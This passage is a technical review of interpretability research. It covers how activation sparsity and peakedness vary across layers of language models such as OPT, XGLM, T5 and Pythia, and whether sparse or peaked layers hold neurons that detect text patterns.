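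OPT is sparse in its early layers, while XGLM becomes more peaked toward its last layer. Sparsity and peakedness are different properties, and one model could show both patterns. For example, an early GELU layer might have 1,000 neurons, of which 10 have an activation of 1 and nearly all the others are close to zero. In a late layer, 500 neurons might have an activation of 1, one an activation of 50, and nearly all the others might be close to zero. If the lowest activation in each layer is −0.17, flatness is about 0.40 in the early layer and 0.08 in the late one. By this score the late layer is much more peaked, even though fifty times as many of its neurons are active.

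The plateau in Llama, Qwen and Pythia is in the residual stream, so it doesn't conflict with any of the neuron profiles. It also comes mostly from a few tokens, whereas the sparsity averages weight all tokens equally.

The same rule applies to LLaDA and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but their profiles differ. The difference may come from the text, since one profile comes from programming problems and the other from a set of general benchmarks. It may also come from averaging over 128 experts, which could hide differences between layers if experts in the same layer vary in opposite directions. Or a model that fills in masked words may distribute its activity differently.

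The differences among the ReLU models are the hardest to attribute to measurement, because exact zeros have the same meaning in all four. T5 is densest at its ends, OPT is sparsest in its first half, and Nemotron-H and the unpenalized model of Cetin and colleagues are most active near the middle. The last two, both recent, are the most similar. Both have very sparse first layers and process text from left to right, but so does OPT, which has no reported peak in the middle. Models with the same architecture and data can also have different profiles, since Cetin and colleagues' penalty moved the peak by a quarter of the model's depth.

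## Why do layers differ in how sparsely they fire?

About half of the neurons in an untrained ReLU layer are active. Training leaves far fewer active in most layers, even though the usual training objective does not reward zero activations. Experiments suggest that the optimization process itself causes this drop, on almost any data. It is much less clear why the drop is larger in some layers than in others. The best-known explanation is that early layers have fewer concepts to store, but it fits only some models.

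### Sparsity without patterns to learn

Li and colleagues considered three possible causes of sparsity: meaningful labels, regularities in natural data, and models large enough to fit their whole training set. They trained a 12-layer image model with ReLU on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and then removed each possible cause. In the table, "sparser" and "denser" are relative to ordinary training.

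| Training data | Early layers | Later layers | Share of neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images with random labels | 1 to 5 sparser | 6 to 12 denser | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels instead of images | 1 to 4 sparser | Last few denser | Under 10% in every layer |
| Unlimited random pixels and labels, never repeated | 1 to 4 sparser | 5 to 8 considerably denser | About 10% to 20% in layers 5 to 8 |

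All these shares are far below 50 percent, so none of the three causes is necessary for sparsity. In the last experiment, the model could not memorize its data because it never saw the same example twice.

The data did change how sparsity varied with depth. Early layers became sparser in all three experiments, including the two in which the images contained no edges, textures or objects. A sparse early layer therefore does not by itself show that its neurons detect anything meaningful. These were image models, and the same shifts might not appear in a language model.

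### Why the first training step lowers activations

Li and colleagues suspect that sparsity comes from the training process, and they prove a result about its first step. Suppose the model's output is the sum of the vectors vⱼ, each multiplied by its neuron's activation aⱼ, and that the error is half the squared distance from a target y. For a neuron i that is firing, the derivative of the error with respect to its activation is

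vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y) = aᵢ|vᵢ|² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · y

Before training, the vectors are random, with an average of zero, and are unrelated to each other and to the target. The second and third terms therefore average to zero. The first term is positive, so increasing the activation increases the error on average, and gradient descent lowers the activation. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to add less noise. Li and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy, the error measure that language models use.

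The proof covers only the last hidden layer, so it can't explain differences between layers. It also covers only the first step, because after one update the vectors are no longer independent of the target. And it doesn't fully explain exact zeros. With squared error, the average push is proportional to aᵢ, so it would shrink an activation toward zero without taking it below. But a neuron uses the same weights for every token, so a change that reduces its large activations can push its small ones below zero.

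### Noise and flat minima

Later theories try to cover the rest of training. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied training with updates so large that the model keeps overshooting and its error stops falling. Each update uses a few random examples, which creates noise that stays strong while the error stays high. They conjecture that this noise favors networks whose outputs are less sensitive to their weights. A ReLU neuron's input weights affect the output only on examples where the neuron fires, so firing on fewer examples reduces this sensitivity.

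In a deep image network, the sparsity coefficient near the output was typically 50 to 60 percent with small training steps and 10 to 20 percent with large ones. This coefficient is the share of activations that are not zero, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Some of the drop could therefore come from neurons becoming near-copies of each other. The theory behind the conjecture has been worked out only for very simple networks.

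A related explanation involves flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely increase the error. If a ReLU neuron's input is well below zero, a small change to its weights doesn't affect the output, so silent neurons make a network more robust to such changes. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that training explicitly for flat minima silenced many activations in a two-layer ReLU network. Ordinary training also tends toward flat minima, and in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) used this to extend the explanation to deep networks.

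Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turned this into an exact equation. For one token, let gᵢ be the derivative of the error with respect to neuron i's activation. The gradient for the neuron's input weights kᵢ is gᵢx if it fires and zero if it doesn't. Squaring the gradients and adding them up over the layer gives

total squared gradient = (number of firing neurons) · |x|² · (average gᵢ² among firing neurons)

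and therefore

number of firing neurons = total squared gradient / (|x|² · average gᵢ² among firing neurons)

Peng and colleagues prove that, averaged over the training data, the numerator equals a measure of flatness, with lower values for flatter minima. (For texts with many tokens, they treat each token as if it had its own copy of the weights.)

The equation holds throughout training, including at the start, so it predicts sparsity only if the ratio falls. In image models, Peng and colleagues found that the numerator and denominator both grew, but the denominator grew faster. The equation also applies to each layer separately. A layer can be sparse because its minimum is flat, its inputs are large, or the error is very sensitive to the neurons that do fire. Researchers could measure all three, but the equation doesn't explain why they would differ between layers.

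In the same paper, Peng and colleagues trained image models with activation functions they designed to have a flat stretch where the output is not zero. In most layers, at least 70 percent of activations ended up on the flat stretch, so most neurons were active but insensitive to small changes in their inputs. The models also included a modification meant to strengthen the effect. The result suggests that training favors the flat part of the function, which for ReLU is at zero, rather than simply lowering activations.

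### Activation function, data and shape

Luo, Song and colleagues (*Sparsing Law*, 2024) trained language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using either ReLU or SiLU in gated layers. They ignored the neurons that contributed least to each layer's output and counted the rest as active. They allowed the same relative error in every layer, set so that the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 1 percent. Unlike a threshold on activations, this rule accounts for the length of vᵢ.

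With more training data, ReLU models became sparser and SiLU models became denser. If D is the amount of data, the share of active neurons A followed

ReLU: A = A₀ + exp(b − cDᵅ)

SiLU: A = A₀ − c/Dᵅ

where c and α are positive and A₀ is the limit with infinite data. All the constants were fitted separately for each model. At every size, the ReLU models were sparser, with similar performance on benchmarks. Findings about how sparsity develops in ReLU models may therefore not apply to models with SiLU.

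The share of active neurons also depended on the model's shape. In ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters, it rose in proportion to the ratio of width to number of layers, up to a ratio of about 114, and then stayed around 8 percent. Size made little difference among models of similar shape. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the limit A₀ rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. Li and colleagues' finding that deeper T5 models are sparser is consistent with the effect of shape, because they added layers without changing the width, which lowers the ratio.

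Developers can also change sparsity after a model's initial training. *ProSparse* (2024) replaced the activation function of LLaMA2-7B with ReLU and continued training with a gradually increasing penalty on activations. Sparsity reached 89 percent, and the model performed comparably to the original.

These averages over whole models show that sparsity depends heavily on design, but they don't explain why some layers are sparser than others.

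### The packing argument

Voita and colleagues attribute the sparsity of OPT's first half to the number of concepts each layer has to represent. Early layers mostly deal with words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so the model can reserve neurons for individual patterns and may have some left over. Later layers deal with meaning and reasoning, where there are far more possible concepts than neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

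If this argument is right, early layers should have more unused neurons, early neurons should respond to fewer different words, and both effects should be stronger in larger models. All three are true of OPT. But Voita and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the first pattern, and they consider it supported whether dead neurons can't fire at all or just respond to very rare patterns, so it is hard to use dead neurons as evidence against it.

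The argument is weaker as an explanation of how many neurons fire on one token. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a typical token involves 10 concepts. If each concept has its own neuron, 1 percent of the neurons fire. With 100,000 possible concepts, there aren't enough neurons for that, but the layer could give each concept a different pair, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. At most 20 neurons, or 2 percent, would then fire on a typical token, even though each neuron would take part in an average of 200 concepts. Density therefore depends on how many concepts are present at once and how many neurons each one uses. The total number of concepts affects density only indirectly, since the layer might need more neurons per concept to distinguish overlapping pairs.

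If later layers need more active neurons, density should increase with depth, but T5's first few layers are denser than its middle ones. Li and colleagues also found no dead neurons in its first encoder layer. The smallest OPT model has dead neurons in its first half even though its layers are the same width as T5-Base's, at 3,072 neurons, so having too few neurons to reserve many for single words doesn't seem to explain T5's pattern.

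The models that Cetin and colleagues trained with a penalty on activations only partly fit the packing argument. With the moderate penalty, the first two layers were the least active, as the argument predicts, but activity peaked in the first half of the model instead of in the later layers. To explain with the packing argument why a penalty alone could move the peak, we would need to explain why the concepts moved too, or why some layers started using fewer neurons per concept.

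Li and colleagues' experiments with random data also give mixed evidence for the packing explanation. With random labels, the model can fit its training set only by memorizing individual images. There are millions of images, far more than there are neurons in the deep layers, so packing could explain why those layers became denser. In the experiment with unlimited data, the model had nothing to memorize, but layers 5 to 8 still became considerably denser.

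Small networks allow a more direct test of whether neurons specialize in single patterns when a model has plenty of them. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for computing the answer. They called a neuron specialized if its weights were closely aligned with a single cluster, then measured how much of each specialized neuron's squared activation came from that cluster.

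| Activation | Neurons that matter for the output | Of these, specialized | Of the specialized, most activation from one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| Gated, ReLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| Gated, SiLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

With ReLU, about 400 neurons (around 16 per cluster) were both specialized and active mostly on their own cluster. Networks can therefore dedicate neurons to single patterns without any explicit requirement to do so, as the packing argument assumes. But most of the ReLU neurons that mattered were not specialized, even though there were more than 150 neurons per cluster, so having enough neurons evidently doesn't ensure that they will specialize.

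### OPT-350m

The OPT model with 350 million parameters differs from the others. Voita and colleagues found no dead neurons in it, and the neurons in its early layers were not limited to firing on a few words each. The packing argument can't easily explain this, because both smaller and larger OPT models have dead neurons.

OPT-350m normalizes its vectors differently from the other OPT models. The others rescale a copy of the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward block, then add the block's output to the unscaled stream. OPT-350m adds the output first and then rescales the stream itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that such seemingly minor details can strongly affect how interpretable a model is, but they don't explain how this difference would prevent neurons from dying. They compared existing models, so another difference between the models could be responsible.

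Peng and colleagues' equation has the size of the layer's input in the denominator. Normalization controls that size, which is one reason to expect it to affect sparsity. When their image model became less sparse late in training on ImageNet-1K, they suspected that the learned scale of the normalization step had shrunk. Each layer learns its own scale, so normalization could make some layers sparser than others, but it would not by itself explain OPT-350m, where the feed-forward layers also receive normalized inputs.

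### Which tokens activate the most neurons?

The number of active neurons depends on the text as well as the model. Cetin and colleagues measured neuron activity on about a million tokens in their model with the moderate penalty, then ranked the distinct tokens by the average number of neurons each activated. They left out tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times.

The tokens with the fewest active neurons included parts of common web addresses ("doi", "nlm", "gov" and "nih") and of contractions ("doesn" and "couldn"), after which the next token is easy to predict. Tokens with the most active neurons included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring". Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model uses more neurons where a token carries more information. The examples fit this conclusion, but they come from the two extremes of the ranking. A direct test would compare the number of active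 neurons with the model's uncertainty about the next token over the whole sample.

This dependence on the token may be fairly stable across models. Luo and colleagues measured the share of neurons that each of 71,549 vocabulary entries activated and found that most entries activated a similar share in models of different sizes.

A token's position also affects how many neurons fire. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the first tokens of a text activate so many neurons because the model has no earlier context to draw on. Some neurons respond to position itself. Voita and colleagues looked for these by measuring the mutual information between a neuron's firing and the token's position, which is how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons each fired in certain ranges of positions, whatever the text was about,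 and together covered all 2,048 positions.

Neurons with such regular, repeating ranges appeared only in the smaller OPT models. Voita and colleagues also trained their own 125M model, in which these neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 150,000. They used a mutual information of 0.05 as the cutoff for a positional neuron. A neuron that fires only at the first five positions has about 0.02, so the cutoff misses some of the sparsest positional neurons.

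### Do unfamiliar inputs give sparser activations?

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder inputs produce sparser representations in Qwen and Llama models. They measured the residual stream after the final layer, at the last token of the prompt, rather than feed-forward neurons. Their main score is the share of the vector's squared length in its largest 10 percent of coordinates.

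This share increased when math problems were harder, when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, when the context was longer, and when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. The relationship is clear for averages but weak for single questions. Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ on 10,000 math problems, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such values. At that correlation, difficulty would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the share.

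One proposed explanation for the pattern is the model's familiarity with its inputs. In a small model trained on artificial facts, representations first became more concentrated, then spread out again as the model mastered its training data. Representations of inputs unlike the training data spread out less and remained sparser.

This is compatible with Cetin and colleagues' finding that predictable tokens activated the fewest neurons in their model. The two results look opposite, but they describe different vectors. A token can activate many neurons whose contributions add up to a few large coordinates in the residual stream. A few outlier coordinates could also dominate Jin and colleagues' score.

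In their test with contexts of different lengths, the results hardly changed in the middle layers and differed only in the final ones. The neuron counts for Nemotron-H also varied most from passage to passage in the layers near the output. For both kinds of vector, the choice of text is therefore most likely to affect the last part of a depth profile.

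## Do sparse or peaked layers hold the pattern detectors?

Searching the layers with the highest sparsity or peakedness is an unreliable way to find pattern detectors. Two ideas suggest this approach: the sparse early layers of OPT contain neurons that fire on a single word, and Bhattacharya and Bojar conjectured in 2023 that sparsity marks shallow processing. But peakedness, at least for a whole layer, is weak evidence of selective neurons, which fire on a narrow range of inputs. Selective neurons usually do detect a pattern in the text, but some respond to something other than its wording or topic.

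### Patterns at every depth

Geva and colleagues first argued that feed-forward neurons detect text patterns. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked 10 neurons at random from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data (the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least 3 of the 25. They labeled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a repeated topic.

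The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. For example, a neuron in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", while a neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows that shared no particular wording. In a larger sample of 1,600 neurons, deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activation less in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons depend less on exact wording.

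Every layer of this model has patterns, but the kind of pattern changes with depth. Geva and colleagues also counted active neurons on 4,000 held-out prefixes. Between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active, and the number fell toward layer 10, where semantic patterns begin to outnumber shallow ones. If sparsity were a sign of shallow processing, activity should be lowest where shallow patterns are most common, not near layer 10.

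The study is also limited as evidence for detectors. If at least 10 percent of neurons are active on an average prefix, an average neuron fires on at least 10 percent of prefixes. The training data has about 100 million tokens, so an average neuron fires at least 10 million times, and the students saw only the strongest 25 firings, or at most one in 400,000. The patterns they found describe what activates a neuron most strongly, not what it responds to the rest of the time. Even among these strongest firings, most neurons had several patterns. Only one student examined each neuron, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

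### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues used a stricter test that considers all of a neuron's firings. To count as a token detector, a neuron must fire almost exclusively on one to five tokens, and nearly every time one of them occurs. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title".

No layer of this model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000, or about a fifth of the vocabulary, because each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't. Voita and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble, in which the members split a task instead of each building on the output of the one before.

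These are the clearest detectors in any of the models discussed here, and they are in sparse layers, but there are far too few of them to explain why those layers are sparse. The model has 64 layers with 36,864 neurons each, about 2.4 million in total. Even if all 5,351 detectors were in the first half of the layers, they would make up only 0.45 percent of the neurons there, or about 167 per layer. By comparison, over 70 percent of the neurons in some layers are dead.

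Many more neurons seem to pass only half of the test. In the largest OPT models, a substantial share of the live neurons in the first half of the layers fire almost exclusively on one to five tokens. Most of these neurons presumably don't fire every time those tokens occur, because otherwise the models would have many more token detectors. They may fire only when the tokens appear in a particular context, which would make them detectors of something narrower than a word.

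The link between sparse layers and token detectors also follows partly from how token detectors are defined. Apart from a few very common tokens such as "the", tokens are rare, so a neuron that fires on only one to five of them has to fire rarely. A layer whose neurons mostly fire often can't have many token detectors, but it could still have neurons that detect a topic or a grammatical role. Voita and colleagues focused this part of their analysis on the first half of the network, so their results don't show that the denser second half lacks other kinds of detectors.

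### What the detectors do with their tokens

Multiplying a neuron's output vector vᵢ by the matrix that produces the model's token scores shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Voita and colleagues found that the detector for "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80 percent of the token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them.

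This makes sense because the residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one, so at some point the current token's identity is no longer needed. In OPT, some neurons subtract this information from the stream, whereas earlier work had assumed that later additions only obscure it.

Newer models may do this in different layers. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They measured the cosine between each neuron's up-projection weights uᵢ and its output weights vᵢ, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When the gate is open, a neuron with a positive cosine adds more of the direction it reads from the residual stream, and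 a neuron with a negative cosine removes some of it.

In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early and early-middle layers and negative near the end. In layers 7 to 11 of Llama 3.2 3B, about half of the neurons had output weights similar to at least one of their two sets of input weights, and most of these neurons reinforced their input. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are organized quite differently from older models, because in OPT and GPT-2 the neurons that remove their input are mostly in early layers.

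For OPT, this conclusion may be too strong. The token detectors are about 0.2 percent of all neurons in the largest OPT model, too few to visibly change a layer's median. A gated model could have thousands of early neurons that subtract the current token and still have a positive median in every early layer. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that Voita and colleagues identified neurons by when they fire rather than by their weights, so the two groups may have studied different kinds of neurons.

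### One phrase, several neurons

Even in early layers, many patterns don't have a neuron of their own. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from only a few neurons. The properties included 21 compounds, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words.

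For each compound, many single neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other word pairs that shared one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a much larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest examples came from German words that begin with "Schönhe".

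The model can still recognize the phrase by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B that fire on "social security". Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. This table uses invented numbers to show how summing can do this.

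| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| credit card | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| hard drive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who looked only at neuron A's strongest activation would call it a detector for "prime factors" and miss its part in recognizing "social security". The scheme suits short phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at each token, so the model never has to represent two at the same position.

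For this scheme to work, neurons should fire only when the input matches closely. That requires large input weights and a strongly negative bias, a constant that the layer adds before the nonlinearity. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers and concluded that these layers spread patterns over shared neurons much more than later layers do.

However, neurons with a single meaning can have the same signature. In a 2024 paper on GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons, which usually have a clear interpretation, also tend to have large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they fire rarely. A neuron that rarely fires may therefore detect one thing or help detect dozens.

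### Context neurons

In the middle layers of Pythia, the sparse probes found neurons that seem dedicated to one kind of text, such as French, patents or Go code. One neuron in Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages, although many of them also use the word.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models use these neurons by setting them to zero one at a time. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 percent. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so other neurons in it probably carry much of the same information.

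Context neurons show that a detector need not fire rarely. A neuron that fires on every French token and no others has an activation frequency equal to the share of French in the sample. If the neuron is either on or off, its kurtosis also depends only on that share. When 1 percent of the sample is French, its kurtosis is 98, and a search for peaked neurons would find it. When half the sample is French, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value, and the same search would rank it last even though the neuron has not changed.

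*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) traced how a context neuron affects later layers. In the fourth of the six layers of Pythia 70M, one neuron distinguishes German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) Fixing this neuron at its average value for English raised the model's error on German text by over 10 percent.

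Part of this effect is direct, because the neuron raises the scores of common German tokens. The rest comes from later layers, where neurons recognize common German sequences of three tokens and help complete them, but only if the German neuron is active. On 189 such sequences, holding the German neuron at a fixed value more than doubled the error. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences that depend on the neuron, so the size of the effect isn't typical of German text. They also tested the sequences after 20 randomly chosen common German words, so the model had a German context but no meaningful sentence to help it guess.

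Here, the model detects a broad context first, and later layers depend on it to recognize specific phrases. Geva and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite order, since they found mostly phrases in the lower layers and topics in the upper ones. The two findings are compatible because Geva and colleagues describe what is most common in each layer of a deeper model, but a late layer clearly can process shallow patterns. The German phrases in Pythia also don't correspond to single neurons, so a search of those layers for selective neurons would probably miss them.

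A selective neuron may also contribute little to the model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point during training. Most soon lost this ability, and removing them had no noticeable effect on predictions. Even the neuron that later became important detected German accurately long before removing it had much effect. Its F1 reached 0.9 by the 13th saved checkpoint, but removing it raised the error by only 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10 percent at checkpoint 100.

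### Shared rankings in XGLM

OPT's sparse layers are near the input, while XGLM's most peaked detector sublayers, as measured by activation flatness, are near the output. Bhattacharya and Bojar (2024) conclude that XGLM's early layers process shallow features and that languages share these layers. If peaked layers were the ones that detect words and phrases, XGLM should do this in its last layers instead.

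They base this on rank correlations. For each language, they add up each neuron's activations over all prefixes and rank the neurons in a layer by this total. They then compare the rankings for two languages using Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks and n is the number of neurons, and there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

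In the detector sublayers, the correlations between languages were high in the early and middle layers of all four models, though they were lower in larger models. English, French and German had consistently high correlations with each other. Bhattacharya and Bojar also compared English sentences from different test sets, and the neuron rankings were again similar in the early and middle layers. They reason that neurons can't be responding to meaning if their ranking doesn't depend on what the sentences are about, so the early detectors must respond to shallow patterns.

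However, a high correlation is also what one would expect if many neurons hardly respond to the text at all. Suppose a layer has four neurons with these totals:

| Neuron | Total for English | Total for German | Rank in English | Rank in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is high because neurons 1 and 2 are strongly active in both languages, which makes the layer look multilingual. A search for language detectors should find neurons 3 and 4, which are clearly more active in one language. Totals over all prefixes are a poor way to find selective neurons of any kind because they favor neurons that are active most of the time.

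This may also explain why the two XGLM papers seem to disagree. In 2023, Bhattacharya and Bojar tested how well individual neurons in the 1.7B model distinguished Czech from English. They concluded that the layers near the input and output are more language-specific than the middle ones. A year later, they described the early layers as shared. As in the table, a layer can have a high rank correlation between two languages and still contain neurons that respond to only one of them.

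Two measures in the 2024 paper also give conflicting results. Bhattacharya and Bojar measured the distance between each prefix in one language and the most similar prefix in the other. By this measure, the detector sublayers become more multilingual with depth in three of the four models, but the rank correlations suggest that the early ones are the most multilingual. The two measures need not agree, because the distances depend on the size of the activations, while the correlations depend only on the order of the totals.

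Bhattacharya and Bojar found higher correlations in the combinator sublayers than in the detector sublayers. The combinator correlations concern coordinates of the layer's output rather than neurons, and a coordinate with a large constant value would rank first in every language. The higher correlations therefore give little information about detectors.

### Making layers sparse on purpose

All the evidence so far comes from models whose sparsity developed on its own. A more direct test is to force a model to be sparse and check whether its neurons become easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this with five-layer models trained on short children's stories. Each layer keeps only the 8 largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

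To score a neuron, a language model first writes a description of it based on the passages that activate it most. Using only that description, the model then decides which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Half of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. The table shows averages over 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
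| Small dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same prediction error as the sparse one | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone improves the score somewhat, but most of the gain comes from the limit. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is good evidence that strong sparsity can cause neurons to specialize. However, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to match the smaller dense model's predictions.

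The implications for ordinary models are less clear. The limit leaves 0.1 percent of neurons active, while T5 averages 2.7 percent, which is very sparse for a model without such a limit. Children's stories also have a small vocabulary and few topics, so 8,192 neurons per layer can cover much more of their content than they could of general text.

Depth also affects the kind of pattern neurons respond to in the sparse model, even though every layer has the same sparsity limit. Korznikov and colleagues traced how the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Some neurons in the first layer fire on the individual words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger and the named character, and neurons in the last three layers promote the verb.

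Mixture-of-experts models provide a test at a much larger scale, because they use only a few of each layer's experts for each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense. They trained sparse probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code, and recorded how well the best single neuron could identify each concept.

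When probed, single neurons in the experts scored higher than those in dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The difference shrank when the probes could use more neurons, which suggests that dense models spread the same information across more neurons. Single neurons also scored higher in models with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent. OLMoE, with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, also beat a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size doesn't explain the result.

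Part of the advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues chose the neurons. For each concept, they used the best layer of a dense model but the best expert of a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, so it has 6,144 candidates, while the dense model they compared it with has 36. Mixtral has 256. Models with sparser routing tend to have more experts, so their best expert would score higher even if their typical neuron were no more selective.

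They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept. If the router spread these evenly, each Qwen3 expert would receive about 310, and about 78 of those would be used for testing. With so few test tokens and thousands of candidates, some experts would get high scores by luck.

The router can also do some of the detecting. Herbst and colleagues began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but routing can change that balance within each expert. If 95 percent of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that always predicts positive has an F1 of 0.97. A neuron in such an expert may seem to have one meaning only because the router has sent most of the other inputs to other experts.

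Korznikov and colleagues cite other work reporting that the active units of mixture-of-experts models still have several meanings. This is compatible with the finding that these units have fewer meanings than dense neurons. Herbst and colleagues compared models with different amounts of sparsity, not layers within a model. Their results give some support to the idea that sparsity encourages selective neurons, but they don't show that a model's sparsest layers have the most of them.

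### From a peaked layer to a selective neuron

We can't infer from a whole layer's sparsity or peakedness whether it holds pattern detectors. A layer can be sparse because most of its neurons are dead, as in OPT, or peaked because one neuron is very active on every token. It can also have many context neurons without being especially sparse. In Geva and colleagues' model, every layer had neurons with recognizable patterns, whether 10 or 50 percent of its neurons were active.

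A layer's largest activations don't carry all of its information about the text. Ye and colleagues took a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only the 10 largest of its 14,336 activations for each token. These accounted for 24 percent of the variance in the layer's output. The accuracy of simple classifiers for properties such as sentiment fell from 0.876 to 0.832, about the same as for a model with random weights and all activations kept (0.837). In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 0.827 to 0.768, below the random model's 0.798. Scores varied widely between tasks, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the pattern detectors are concentrated in the largest activations.

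The inference works better for a single neuron whose activation peaks on a few tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that universal neurons in GPT-2 have high kurtosis and usually clear meanings. But they selected universal neurons first and then measured kurtosis, so their result is weaker evidence that a neuron with high kurtosis has a clear meaning. Only about 1.3 percent of the neurons in GPT2-medium are universal. Even if all of them were in the top 10 percent by kurtosis, they would make up only 13 percent of that group. The other 87 percent might also have clear meanings, or they might respond to many unrelated phrases, like the neurons in Pythia that help recognize "social security". High kurtosis is a good reason to examine a neuron, but it doesn't show that the neuron detects only one pattern.

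Their comparison ranks neurons only within a layer, so it gives no reason to prefer one layer over another.

### From a selective neuron to a text pattern

When a neuron fires on a narrow range of inputs, those inputs usually have something recognizable in common. Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests on the universal neurons of GPT-2. Each test measured how much of a neuron's variance a simple property of the text could explain. They found several families of neurons at different depths. The table shows where each family occurs in GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers.

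| Family | What the neurons respond to or do | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Fire on one word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Fire at certain positions, whatever the text | First three layers |
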